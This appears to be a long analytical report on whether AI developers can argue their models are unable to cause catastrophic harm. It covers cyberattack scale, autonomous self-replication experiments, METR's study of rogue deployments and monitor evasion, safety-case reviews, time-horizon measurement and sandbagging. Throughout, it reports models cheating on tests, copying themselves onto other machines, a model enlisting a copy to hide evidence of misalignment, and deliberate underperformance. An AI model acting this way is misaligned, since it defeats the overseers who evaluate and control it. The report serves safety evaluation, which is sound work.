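Breaking into a company's systems is serious, but attackers often do it without causing a catastrophe. To do damage on the scale of the thresholds in law and company policy, a model would have to reach many targets or a few critical ones, stay in control long enough to do harm, and do more damage than the victims could quickly repair.

A model could reach a large scale by attacking many small networks separately. Suppose it took over 30 per cent of weakly defended networks, the rate at which Mythos Preview succeeded in The Last Ones. (That rate comes from only ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.) A thousand attempts would give it about 300 networks. To cause $1 billion of damage, the threshold in California's SB 53, it would have to do about $3.3 million of damage to each. This is conceivable, though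 a court might not treat 300 separate break-ins as the single incident that the law requires. To cause $200 billion of damage, in line with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it would have to do nearly $670 million to each, which is more than almost any small company has to lose.

The model would also need a lot of computing power. At the price Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, an attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on how many of them the model wrote rather than read. A thousand attempts would cost up to $4 million. A company might not notice this among its other computing bills, but a model that had escaped would have to get the money or the computers itself.

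A flaw in widely used software offers a faster route. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives the example of Log4j, a common software component. A flaw discovered in it in 2021 put millions of systems at risk overnight. The 2017 attacks WannaCry and NotPetya used flaws in Windows to spread between computers without further human effort. Models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems have the hardest technical skill that such an attack requires. But the incidents involving AI models fell far short of this scale. The software that Mythos 5 published reached 15 systems, while the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed 8.5 million.

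There is little evidence about how long a model could maintain access to a network. The agents spent about two days inside Hugging Face, and Anthropic's longest run lasted 34 hours, while skilled human attackers sometimes stay inside a network for months. But none of the models had much reason to stay longer, and a short attack can be enough to cause a catastrophe if it spreads automatically.

Defenders can use the same models, and the rise in Firefox fixes suggests that many do. In the long run this may favour defence, because attackers can't use a flaw once it has been fixed. The danger is greatest between the discovery of a flaw and the time everyone has installed the fix. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Epoch AI expects that if models with these abilities became widely available, organisations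 would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

Recovery is the least tested part of the argument. A company with good backups can restore deleted records in days, but a damaged power station might take months to repair. The harm from an attack therefore depends on backups, spare parts and emergency plans. An inability claim that relies on them can become false even when the model stays the same, for example if more hospitals come to depend on the same software supplier.

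### Which claims are still arguable

| Claim about the strongest models | Can a developer still make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot attack a small, weakly defended network by itself | No | Mythos Preview did so in simulation |
| It cannot exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software | No | GPT-6 Astra did so in OpenAI's tests |
| It cannot break into a real organisation without human guidance | No | Models from two companies have done so |
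| It cannot hold on to a well-defended network while defenders respond | Perhaps | Hugging Face removed its attackers, but their aims were limited and many had already stopped |
| It cannot do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident | Only with difficulty | One flaw in common software might be enough |
| It cannot kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Yes, but with weak evidence | No known cyberattack has done so, and recovery usually limits the damage |

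The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence for the last claim, because it may partly reflect what attackers wanted. Human attackers have usually wanted money, secrets or a limited military advantage, and most of them would have suffered from a general collapse. A scheming model might not have the same reasons for restraint.

Better tests could strengthen or refute the claim about defended networks. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. The July attack suggests that tests on these ranges should also include large groups of agents, with enough computing power to show where their progress stops. Even if the agents clearly failed, the tests would not show how much damage a model could do with one flaw in widely used software, because no range contains the millions of computers that such an attack would reach.

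## Could a model copy itself and keep running without permission?

If a model can copy itself to other networks, its copies can keep running after defenders remove it from one of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all treated this ability, called autonomous replication, as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI.

### Four necessary steps

AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's own weights, getting money or computing power, installing working copies on new machines, and keeping them running while people try to regain control.

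A model cannot replicate more often than it succeeds at its weakest step, so a developer claiming inability needs strong evidence about only one of the four steps. AISI intended its tests to support such claims, because a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate. Passing every test does not prove that a model can replicate, since it might still fail to put the tasks together.

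Being unable to do one step of copying itself doesn't stop a model that can avoid that step. For example, a model whose weights are secret would have to steal them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that two people have to approve access to the weights at Anthropic and OpenAI. But an open-weight model wouldn't have to steal its weights, because anyone can download them.

A closed model also has options that don't require copying its own weights. It could copy only the software that gives it its tools and instructions, and have each copy send requests to the original model over the internet. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) let closed models replicate this way in its tests. These copies depend on the developer, who can cut off their access to the model. A closed model could also install an open-weight model in its place, but that model would probably be weaker and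 might not share its aims.

A harm inability argument can't rely much on this step, because it doesn't count safeguards such as two-person approval and may have to hold even after the model is stolen.

A model could also get around the second step by breaking into computers instead of renting them. It would then not need money for them or have to pass the identity checks that renting often involves. As models get better at hacking, their failures at earning money or passing identity checks become weaker evidence that they cannot replicate.

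### Tests of the separate steps

In an early set of tests published in 2023, METR gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest.

RepliBench is larger, with 20 families of tasks. In one, the model has to open an account with a cloud-computing provider, and in another it has to install itself across a network of machines so that each copy can make further copies. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where it could.

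AISI tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. A model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single tries would meet this standard. Such a low standard suits an inability claim, because a rogue model could keep trying unless a failure gave it away.

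All seven models failed a simulated identity check. They also struggled to get past realistic protections on the weights and to set up lasting copies from scratch. AISI expected models to get much better at the identity check as image generators improved. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed identity checks among the steps that models could not reliably complete.

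AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows overall scores rising quickly across 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. They were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. With scores this high, a developer would have to base an inability claim on the particular tasks that models still failed rather than on the overall score.

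### Tests of the whole sequence

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested most of the sequence at once in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each model started on one server and had to break into a second, copy a model across and get the copy to answer questions. Open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, and the test did not cover whether they could steal their own weights.

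The weakest step changed across three versions of Claude released over nine months. The table shows how many attempts reached each stage.

| Stage | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the second server | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copy | 4 | 26 | 34 |
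| Got the copy to respond | 2 (6%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

On these easy targets, the models that failed did so after breaking in. Opus 4 broke in every time but usually failed to move the weights, which took up about 119 gigabytes. Opus 4.5 could usually move the weights but rarely got the copy to respond. If it had been as reliable as Opus 4.6 at getting the copy to respond, with no other improvement, its overall success rate would have been about 60 per cent instead of 16.

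The figures leave out refusals. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts and succeeded in 12 of the other 36 (33 per cent). Leaving out refusals is right for a harm inability argument, because a scheming model would not refuse a task that furthered its goals.

In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. In the main test, only 33 per cent of the model's attempts produced a working copy, so many such chains would break unless the copies could try again.

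The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw, ran no defensive software, and stored login details where an intruder could find them. The researchers also told the models which machine to attack and made sure it had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable.

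Anthropic has studied whether a model could replicate itself without such servers, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman tested models on cheap hardware and on a simulated network of eight Android devices. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole process on the network, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

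Critics think the experiments were too easy to support this warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ. Kurtzer objected that Anthropic told the models to spread and let anyone access the devices without a password.

The missing password is a stronger objection than the instruction to spread, which is fair in a test of ability. Without a password on the devices, the models did not have to break in. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success for this reason. The model directing the process also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. The chain of Qwen models had neither weakness, but it needed much more powerful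 machines.

A developer who tests only the first copy of a model may underestimate what later copies can do. In Anthropic's experiments, when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model on a device rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

### METR's study of four AI companies

A model inside an AI company is much better placed to copy itself than one outside, because the company has enormous computing power and its agents already have permission to use some of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

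Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored agents. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). A harm inability argument depends mainly on the evidence about means.

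The evidence on whether models had the means was mixed. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The best models could do almost all of METR's software tasks, even ones that take a professional 10 or 20 hours, so these tasks could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

METR also set eight open-ended challenges and looked at how agents performed in real work. It found them much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one test, Anthropic's best internal models had to tell 16 effective plans for defeating the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and they did little better than chance. A test with only 32 plans could miss a modest skill, but this is a poor result for models that write software so well. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as possible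 with $5,000 and four days of internet access, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one programming task. 80,000 Hours suggests that an agent might likewise start a rogue deployment to get more computing power for a task, without any long-term plan. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain lasting power.

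To assess opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model. The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes, as monitors can cover a model's written reasoning. The researcher estimated that a misaligned model would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

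METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

The study was less independent than an official inspection would be. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. Companies could also remove private information about themselves, though METR says this information was not important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report.

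### Minimal and robust deployments

In a minimal rogue deployment, an agent takes about as much computing power as the employee it works for could use, runs other agents on it, and hides this from an employee who is not looking closely. This requires little more than ordinary engineering skill and the permissions many agents already have.

A rogue deployment can be more or less robust to detection and shutdown. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. To do either, agents would have to avoid serious mistakes for weeks, keep their access, set up backups and leave no inconsistencies in the company's many records.

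Robustness therefore depends on people as well as on the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a deployment has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each day when investigators are looking for it, and a 1 per cent chance when nobody is. With the same model, the deployment would have about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 30 days in the first case and about a 74 per cent chance in the second.

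This makes METR's conclusion hard to use in a harm inability argument. An investigation by the company is a control measure, and if nobody investigates, even a minimal deployment might last a long time. The conclusion is better evidence for harm control, because it suggests that a company that noticed a rogue deployment could end it. The agents' poor judgement is still relevant to inability, because it would also hinder them outside the company, where they would have to deal with cloud providers, banks and police.

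METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave some support to this forecast, because the agents coordinated in the way a large rogue deployment would need to. It was not a full rogue deployment, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a more limited test of survival, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service an agent runs to see whether the agent copies itself elsewhere. An agent that passed would have shown that it could escape a routine process, which is much easier than escaping people who were trying to find it.

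### From copies to a catastrophe

Copies of a model do little harm just by running. AISI thinks the consequences could range from a nuisance like a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the worst case, in which copies spread around the world, hide, resist shutdown and keep improving until people permanently lose control.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their formal rules. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate, but the 2026 version dropped that requirement. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked harms to a research category in 2025. As a result, neither company has to show that a model cannot replicate before releasing it.

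For a population of copies to last, it has to grow faster than people can remove it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) writes this condition as:

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

METR's rogue replication threat model, from November 2024, describes how a population of AI agents outside human control might grow large enough to be dangerous. The agents would earn money, buy computing power with it and evade attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Objections to this scenario are about revenue, scale and detection.

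METR calculated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking over 5 per cent of one common type of email fraud. A server able to run the smaller models in the experiments by Air and colleagues costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. At those prices, $200 million would pay for roughly 11,000 to 23,000 copies for a year. But Opus 4.7 could not earn a dollar in four days, so in early 2026 there was still little evidence that agents could win any share of a criminal market. Copies running on hacked computers would not need income to pay for servers.

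The most capable models need the most hardware, so a frontier model would have to find specialised machines for every copy, while the models that can spread easily are weaker. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, describes the result as "a worm with a planner attached". (A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself.) More copies do not make the model more capable, though they may achieve more together, as the agents did in July.

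Copying a model involves very large file transfers and heavy use of expensive chips, which should make it detectable, although both are routine at companies that work with AI. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite an estimate that organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. If every copy made just one more each day and nobody removed any, a single copy would become 1,024 in those 10 days. That growth would require more than a thousand vulnerable servers with the right chips, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have.

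Household devices are far more plentiful. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of copies on such devices to double every few days, and point out that there would be no central point to shut off. If the population doubled every three days and no copies were removed, it would grow from one infected device to a million in about two months.

Those million devices could do little work. In Anthropic's test, it took 15 Android TV boxes to run one small model at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. At that rate, a million boxes would produce about 2.2 billion tokens a day. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack, so the boxes could make only about 22 attempts a day, using a model much weaker than Claude Mythos Preview. More efficient small models or more powerful household devices could raise this limit, even if models became no better at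 copying themselves.

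## How complete can the tests be?

An inability claim can be wrong because nobody thought to run a relevant test. For example, a developer that assumed in 2025 that copies of a model could run only on data-centre machines would have had no reason to test whether a model could spread across household devices. Its conclusion that the model could not replicate might have been wrong even if every replication test it ran was accurate.

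### Three demands on the tests

Balesni and colleagues set out the conditions under which failed tests can support an inability claim. The first is that the capability graph must contain every ability through which the model could cause the harm. The household devices are an example of how this can go wrong. If the graph omits a route to the harm, further testing of the abilities it includes will not help.

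The developer must also test every ability on the graph, or have good reason to think that a model that does badly on the existing tests would also do badly on the missing ones. Performance on one task does not always predict performance on another. In 2025 METR noted that agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. A developer that tested only the vending machine task, and assumed the agents would be just as bad at programming, would have badly underestimated them.

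Finally, the tests must resemble real use closely enough to predict what the model could do there. Suppose a model starts a test with no information and fails to work out how a company's safety checks operate. In real use, the same model can read internal documents and keep notes from earlier jobs, so it may have very little to work out.

Failure on an unrealistic test can still be good evidence of inability if the test is easier than the real task. This would have been true of failure on AISI's simulated networks, which were easier to attack than many real ones. But Balesni and colleagues expect the gap between tests and real use to grow as models take on more complex work. They also point out that some abilities may appear only after release, when a model interacts with millions of people and with other AI systems.

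### Searching for missing routes

Developers try to meet the first demand through threat modelling, working out in advance how a harm could come about. Balesni and colleagues recommend involving many kinds of expert and updating the graph as research advances, but they know of no agreed procedure for making sure nothing is missing.

Anthropic's August 2026 report addresses this problem by separating the harm that misaligned models might cause through its eight pathways from the harm they might cause in any other way. It claims that the risk from other pathways is low. Its main reason is that Anthropic looked carefully and found no others that mattered.

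A careful search for routes to a harm is some evidence that none are missing, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a missing route. One team cannot easily judge this about its own work. A second team's list allows a rough estimate, using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team lists 8 routes and another team, which has not seen the first list, finds 10. If 5 routes appear on both lists, the second team found five-eighths of the first team's routes. If it found the same share of all routes, there are 16 in total. The teams have found 13 between them, so about 3 are missing. If 7 routes had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be between 11 and 12, and the teams would have found 11 of them.

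This estimate will be too low if some routes are hard for everyone to think of. That is likely in AI safety, where most teams have read the same papers. The estimate also counts all routes equally, though one missing route may be more dangerous than all the others.

Records of real incidents can reveal routes that no team imagined. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing incidents that happen inside AI companies. METR (2026) had already used such incidents in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A tester who assumed the model would work alone would not have listed this route.

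Incident records can justify adding routes to the graph but not removing them, because they contain only what somebody noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its bioweapon classifiers and then had to revise an earlier risk rating. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol's bad behaviour, but said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer incidents, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

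Hazard analysis, used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is more systematic. Engineers define the system, identify what could go wrong with it, and record each hazard's causes, consequences and severity. Other people can then check whether the engineers skipped a part. The analysis can still miss hazards if the description of the system is incomplete, but reviewers can spot an omission from a diagram more easily than a hazard nobody imagined.

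### The Google DeepMind case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Phuong and colleagues published in 2025, shows what these methods can find. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people spent about four person-months reviewing it. They read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing them, so that they would not all focus on the same few problems.

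The safety case considers three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers thought this a useful start, but found no structured record of hazards and no argument that the list was complete. (Google DeepMind may have had such documents and not published them.) The reviewers added other routes to harm. For example, an employee might mistakenly give a model far more access than its job requires, or a company might hand over so much work to models that its staff no longer understood their own systems. Both could happen without a misaligned model, but a scheming model could exploit them.

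The reviewers also diagrammed the system that a company would deploy. It has eleven components, including the model's tools and memory, the software that assembles its instructions, and the people who assign and review its work. Google DeepMind had tested only one of these, the model itself. The other components could make up for some of the model's weaknesses. For example, a model that is poor at working out its situation may not need to if its instructions and stored notes describe that situation.

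This affected how much the reviewers thought the test results proved. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

Google DeepMind's theory is that severe harm requires both situational awareness and top human-level stealth. If that is right, a model that lacks either one could not cause severe harm by any route, including those nobody has thought of, so Google DeepMind did not need a complete list of harms. Its case uses the theory to argue scheming inability, but the theory would work equally well in a harm inability argument. If any route does not require both abilities, however, the tests provide no reassurance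 about that route.

The theory had little supporting evidence. For stealth, the case cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with supervised employees. For situational awareness, the case cited papers that, in the reviewers' view, showed only that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

The reviewers answered by citing two accidents in which nobody at either company had hidden anything. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, faulty new code at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

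An accident can refute the claim that a harm is impossible to cause deliberately. Google DeepMind's premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. An employee who wanted to crash millions of computers could have made the change that CrowdStrike made by mistake. Someone acting on purpose could also choose a more damaging change, make it at a worse time, and claim it was a mistake if a colleague caught it.

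The accidents are weaker evidence about how often such an attempt would succeed. Software companies release enormous numbers of changes, and most errors do little damage. Suppose one faulty change in 10,000 gets through and causes a disaster. An employee with a single chance would almost certainly fail. A model that made 10,000 faulty changes would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster, but so many errors would make people suspicious. Stealth would then matter again, because the model would need to hide the pattern.

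Whether the accidents count as severe harm depends on the threshold. Google DeepMind's case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own minimum: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure meets this minimum, but Knight Capital's losses were less than half the financial threshold. Both accidents fall far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Each accident also came from one bad change, so we can learn little from them about harms that take months, such as steadily undermining a company's safety research.

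These points refute the theory as a general rule, at least for harms of around $1 billion, but they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such a harm. Google DeepMind could repair the argument by showing that the model had no access to any channel through which one bad change could do that much damage. The repaired argument would be about one deployment, and it would need the description of the deployment setting that the reviewers could not find.

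The case would also need a clear expiry date. Google DeepMind expected it to cover immediate successors for about four months, but did not link this period to any measurable change in the models. The case relies on the models lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers point out that developers are working hard to build those abilities, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is a better product.

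The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had meant it only as research. They considered it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, and blamed its gaps on the state of the field.

### Bounding every harm at once

In 2025, METR tried another way to avoid listing every harm. It argued that the best models lacked the general ability to carry out projects as demanding as those that could lead to an AI takeover. It measured this ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans.

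The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, shows how the method works. METR had the model attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, and knew roughly how long each would take a person. It then fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

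METR then asked how much OpenAI's models might improve in six months. It combined a high estimate of the current horizon with a fast rate of growth, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using a similar model before the release. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours.

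Finally, METR judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be unable to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to replicate and survive in the real world while people tried to stop it. It treated the horizon as a rough upper limit on real-world ability because agents usually did worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. METR considered those two abilities the main precursors of an AI takeover, so it thought the risk of a takeover was probably low if a model lacked both, though it acknowledged that there might be other routes.

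Sabotage inside an AI company was one of these other routes. METR had assessed it for GPT-5 but left it out in November because METR found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover. The bound also depended on the assumption that no breakthrough would disrupt the trend, and on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model, which METR did not independently verify.

A model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its time horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80 per cent horizon of about 30 minutes. If the curve through this point and its 50 per cent horizon also holds for longer tasks, the model would have about a 16 per cent chance of completing a 20-hour task, and about an even chance of completing it at least once in four independent attempts.

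Some harms also take very little time. Knight Capital's losses built up in 45 minutes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run in which an agent took 98 actions. Only two changed anything outside the agent's own work, but they mattered far more than the length of the run: the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A time horizon is therefore most useful for harms that require a long project, such as building a large population of copies, and much less useful when a model already has access to something important.

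### When models outgrow the tests

A harm inability argument depends on an upper limit on what a model can do. A test can provide that limit only if the model fails enough of its tasks. Once a model solves nearly every task, the test is saturated, and the score shows only that the model is at least that good.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) warned that extending the GPT-5 approach to more capable models would take considerable work. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. Five months later, it could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

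The immediate problem was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up, and Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
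| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as success raised Sol's estimated horizon more than twentyfold. Seven months earlier, it had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Excluding the cheating attempts did not solve the problem either, because METR then had no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

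METR did not consider any of the three figures robust and could not tell from them whether Sol was below the 20-hour ceiling it had projected for OpenAI's models the previous November. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well have been right, but a trend is weak support for a claim that a model cannot do something, because the claim has to hold even if progress suddenly speeds up.

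Longer tasks would help, but they are hard to make. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) puts a month of skilled work at 167 hours, so timing three people on a single month-long task would take about 500 hours. That study follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours when fitting its trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that extending the method beyond the current limit of about 30 hours would be difficult. Even if testers managed it, difficulty might not keep rising with length in the same way. A month-long task might be much harder than a week-long one, or it might be mostly the same work repeated.

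A reliably measured time horizon of several days would also be less reassuring than one of a few hours. METR argued in 2025 that the dangerous projects would take more ability than a 20-hour horizon implied. If a model were well past 20 hours, its developer would need a new estimate of how demanding those projects are, and it can't get one by timing people as they carry out the projects.

Tests of judgement may provide a better upper limit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could argue that a catastrophe requires the kind of judgement that models still lack. It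 would have to show that the harm depends on such judgement, and that a model could not make up for poor judgement by trying many times.

### Teams of agents

These time horizons describe agents working alone, but companies now sell models that work in teams. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one test by itself and 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among several agents. The gain is small, but the test left little room for a larger one. METR's findings about the July attack on Hugging Face suggest a larger benefit from teamwork.

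Agents that share results can succeed much more often than the same number working separately. Suppose a task has four steps and an agent has a 5 per cent chance of completing each one. A single agent would finish the task about once in 160,000 attempts. If a hundred agents each tried once, working separately, the chance that at least one would finish is about 1 in 1,600. But if all hundred tried each step and the first to succeed passed its result to the rest, the group would finish about 98 per cent of the time. Copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a very low score for one agent may be poor evidence of what a hundred cooperating agents could do.

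Google DeepMind did not state in its safety case how many copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would be running. Barrett and colleagues note that in other work the company had identified risks from interacting agents, but that its safety framework did not cover them. They also doubt that human oversight works as well for AI models as for employees, because models work faster, can produce more than people have time to review, and are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

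To claim harm inability for a team of agents, a developer would have to test groups as large as the model could realistically assemble. If the claim is absolute, the only limit on group size is the computing power that the model, or someone who stole it, could obtain. A single trial with a thousand agents could cost millions of dollars, and one trial in which the agents failed would prove little, so the developer would have to pay for many.

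## Could the model be more capable than the tests show?

Even tests that cover every route to a harm can underestimate a model. The testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Testers can improve a poor set-up with more skill, time and money. Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with because it may continue however good the set-up is.

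Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability to avoid restrictions from one that puts too little effort into safety work, such as checking code for flaws, which is a form of sabotage. A hidden ability threatens the inability claim because people deciding whether to release a model treat a low score as a sign that the ability is missing, as *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) explains.

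### Bringing out a model's best performance

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Balesni and colleagues require testers either to get close to the model's best possible performance or to have a sound way of estimating how far that performance exceeds the test score.

Better tools can greatly improve a model's test results. In early 2026 Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a small program that does heavy calculation. With a new scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, the model made the program run 427 times faster, more than double its result with Anthropic's standard set-up. Anthropic had set a threshold of a 300-fold speedup, which it considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. A developer using only the standard set-up would have reported a speedup of less than 214-fold, more than a quarter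 below the threshold, even though the model could exceed it.

Repeated attempts also help a model succeed, but only if it gets feedback on which attempt worked. Trying to break into a server gives that feedback immediately, while writing a misleading research summary may never show whether anyone was fooled. Testers should therefore allow many attempts at tasks where the model would get this feedback in the real world.

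A larger thinking budget lets the model write more reasoning before it answers or acts. A model tested with a small budget may score well below what it could achieve with a larger one. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress in simulated network attacks when AISI stopped them at 100 million tokens.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance more than better instructions can. In the 2025 persuasion experiment, the largest gain from extra training was almost twice the largest gain from better instructions. Balesni and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on correct solutions whenever possible, using the best available scaffold, and repeatedly finding and fixing the model's mistakes. Testers often do less, as Anthropic did in its sabotage tests of Opus 4.6.

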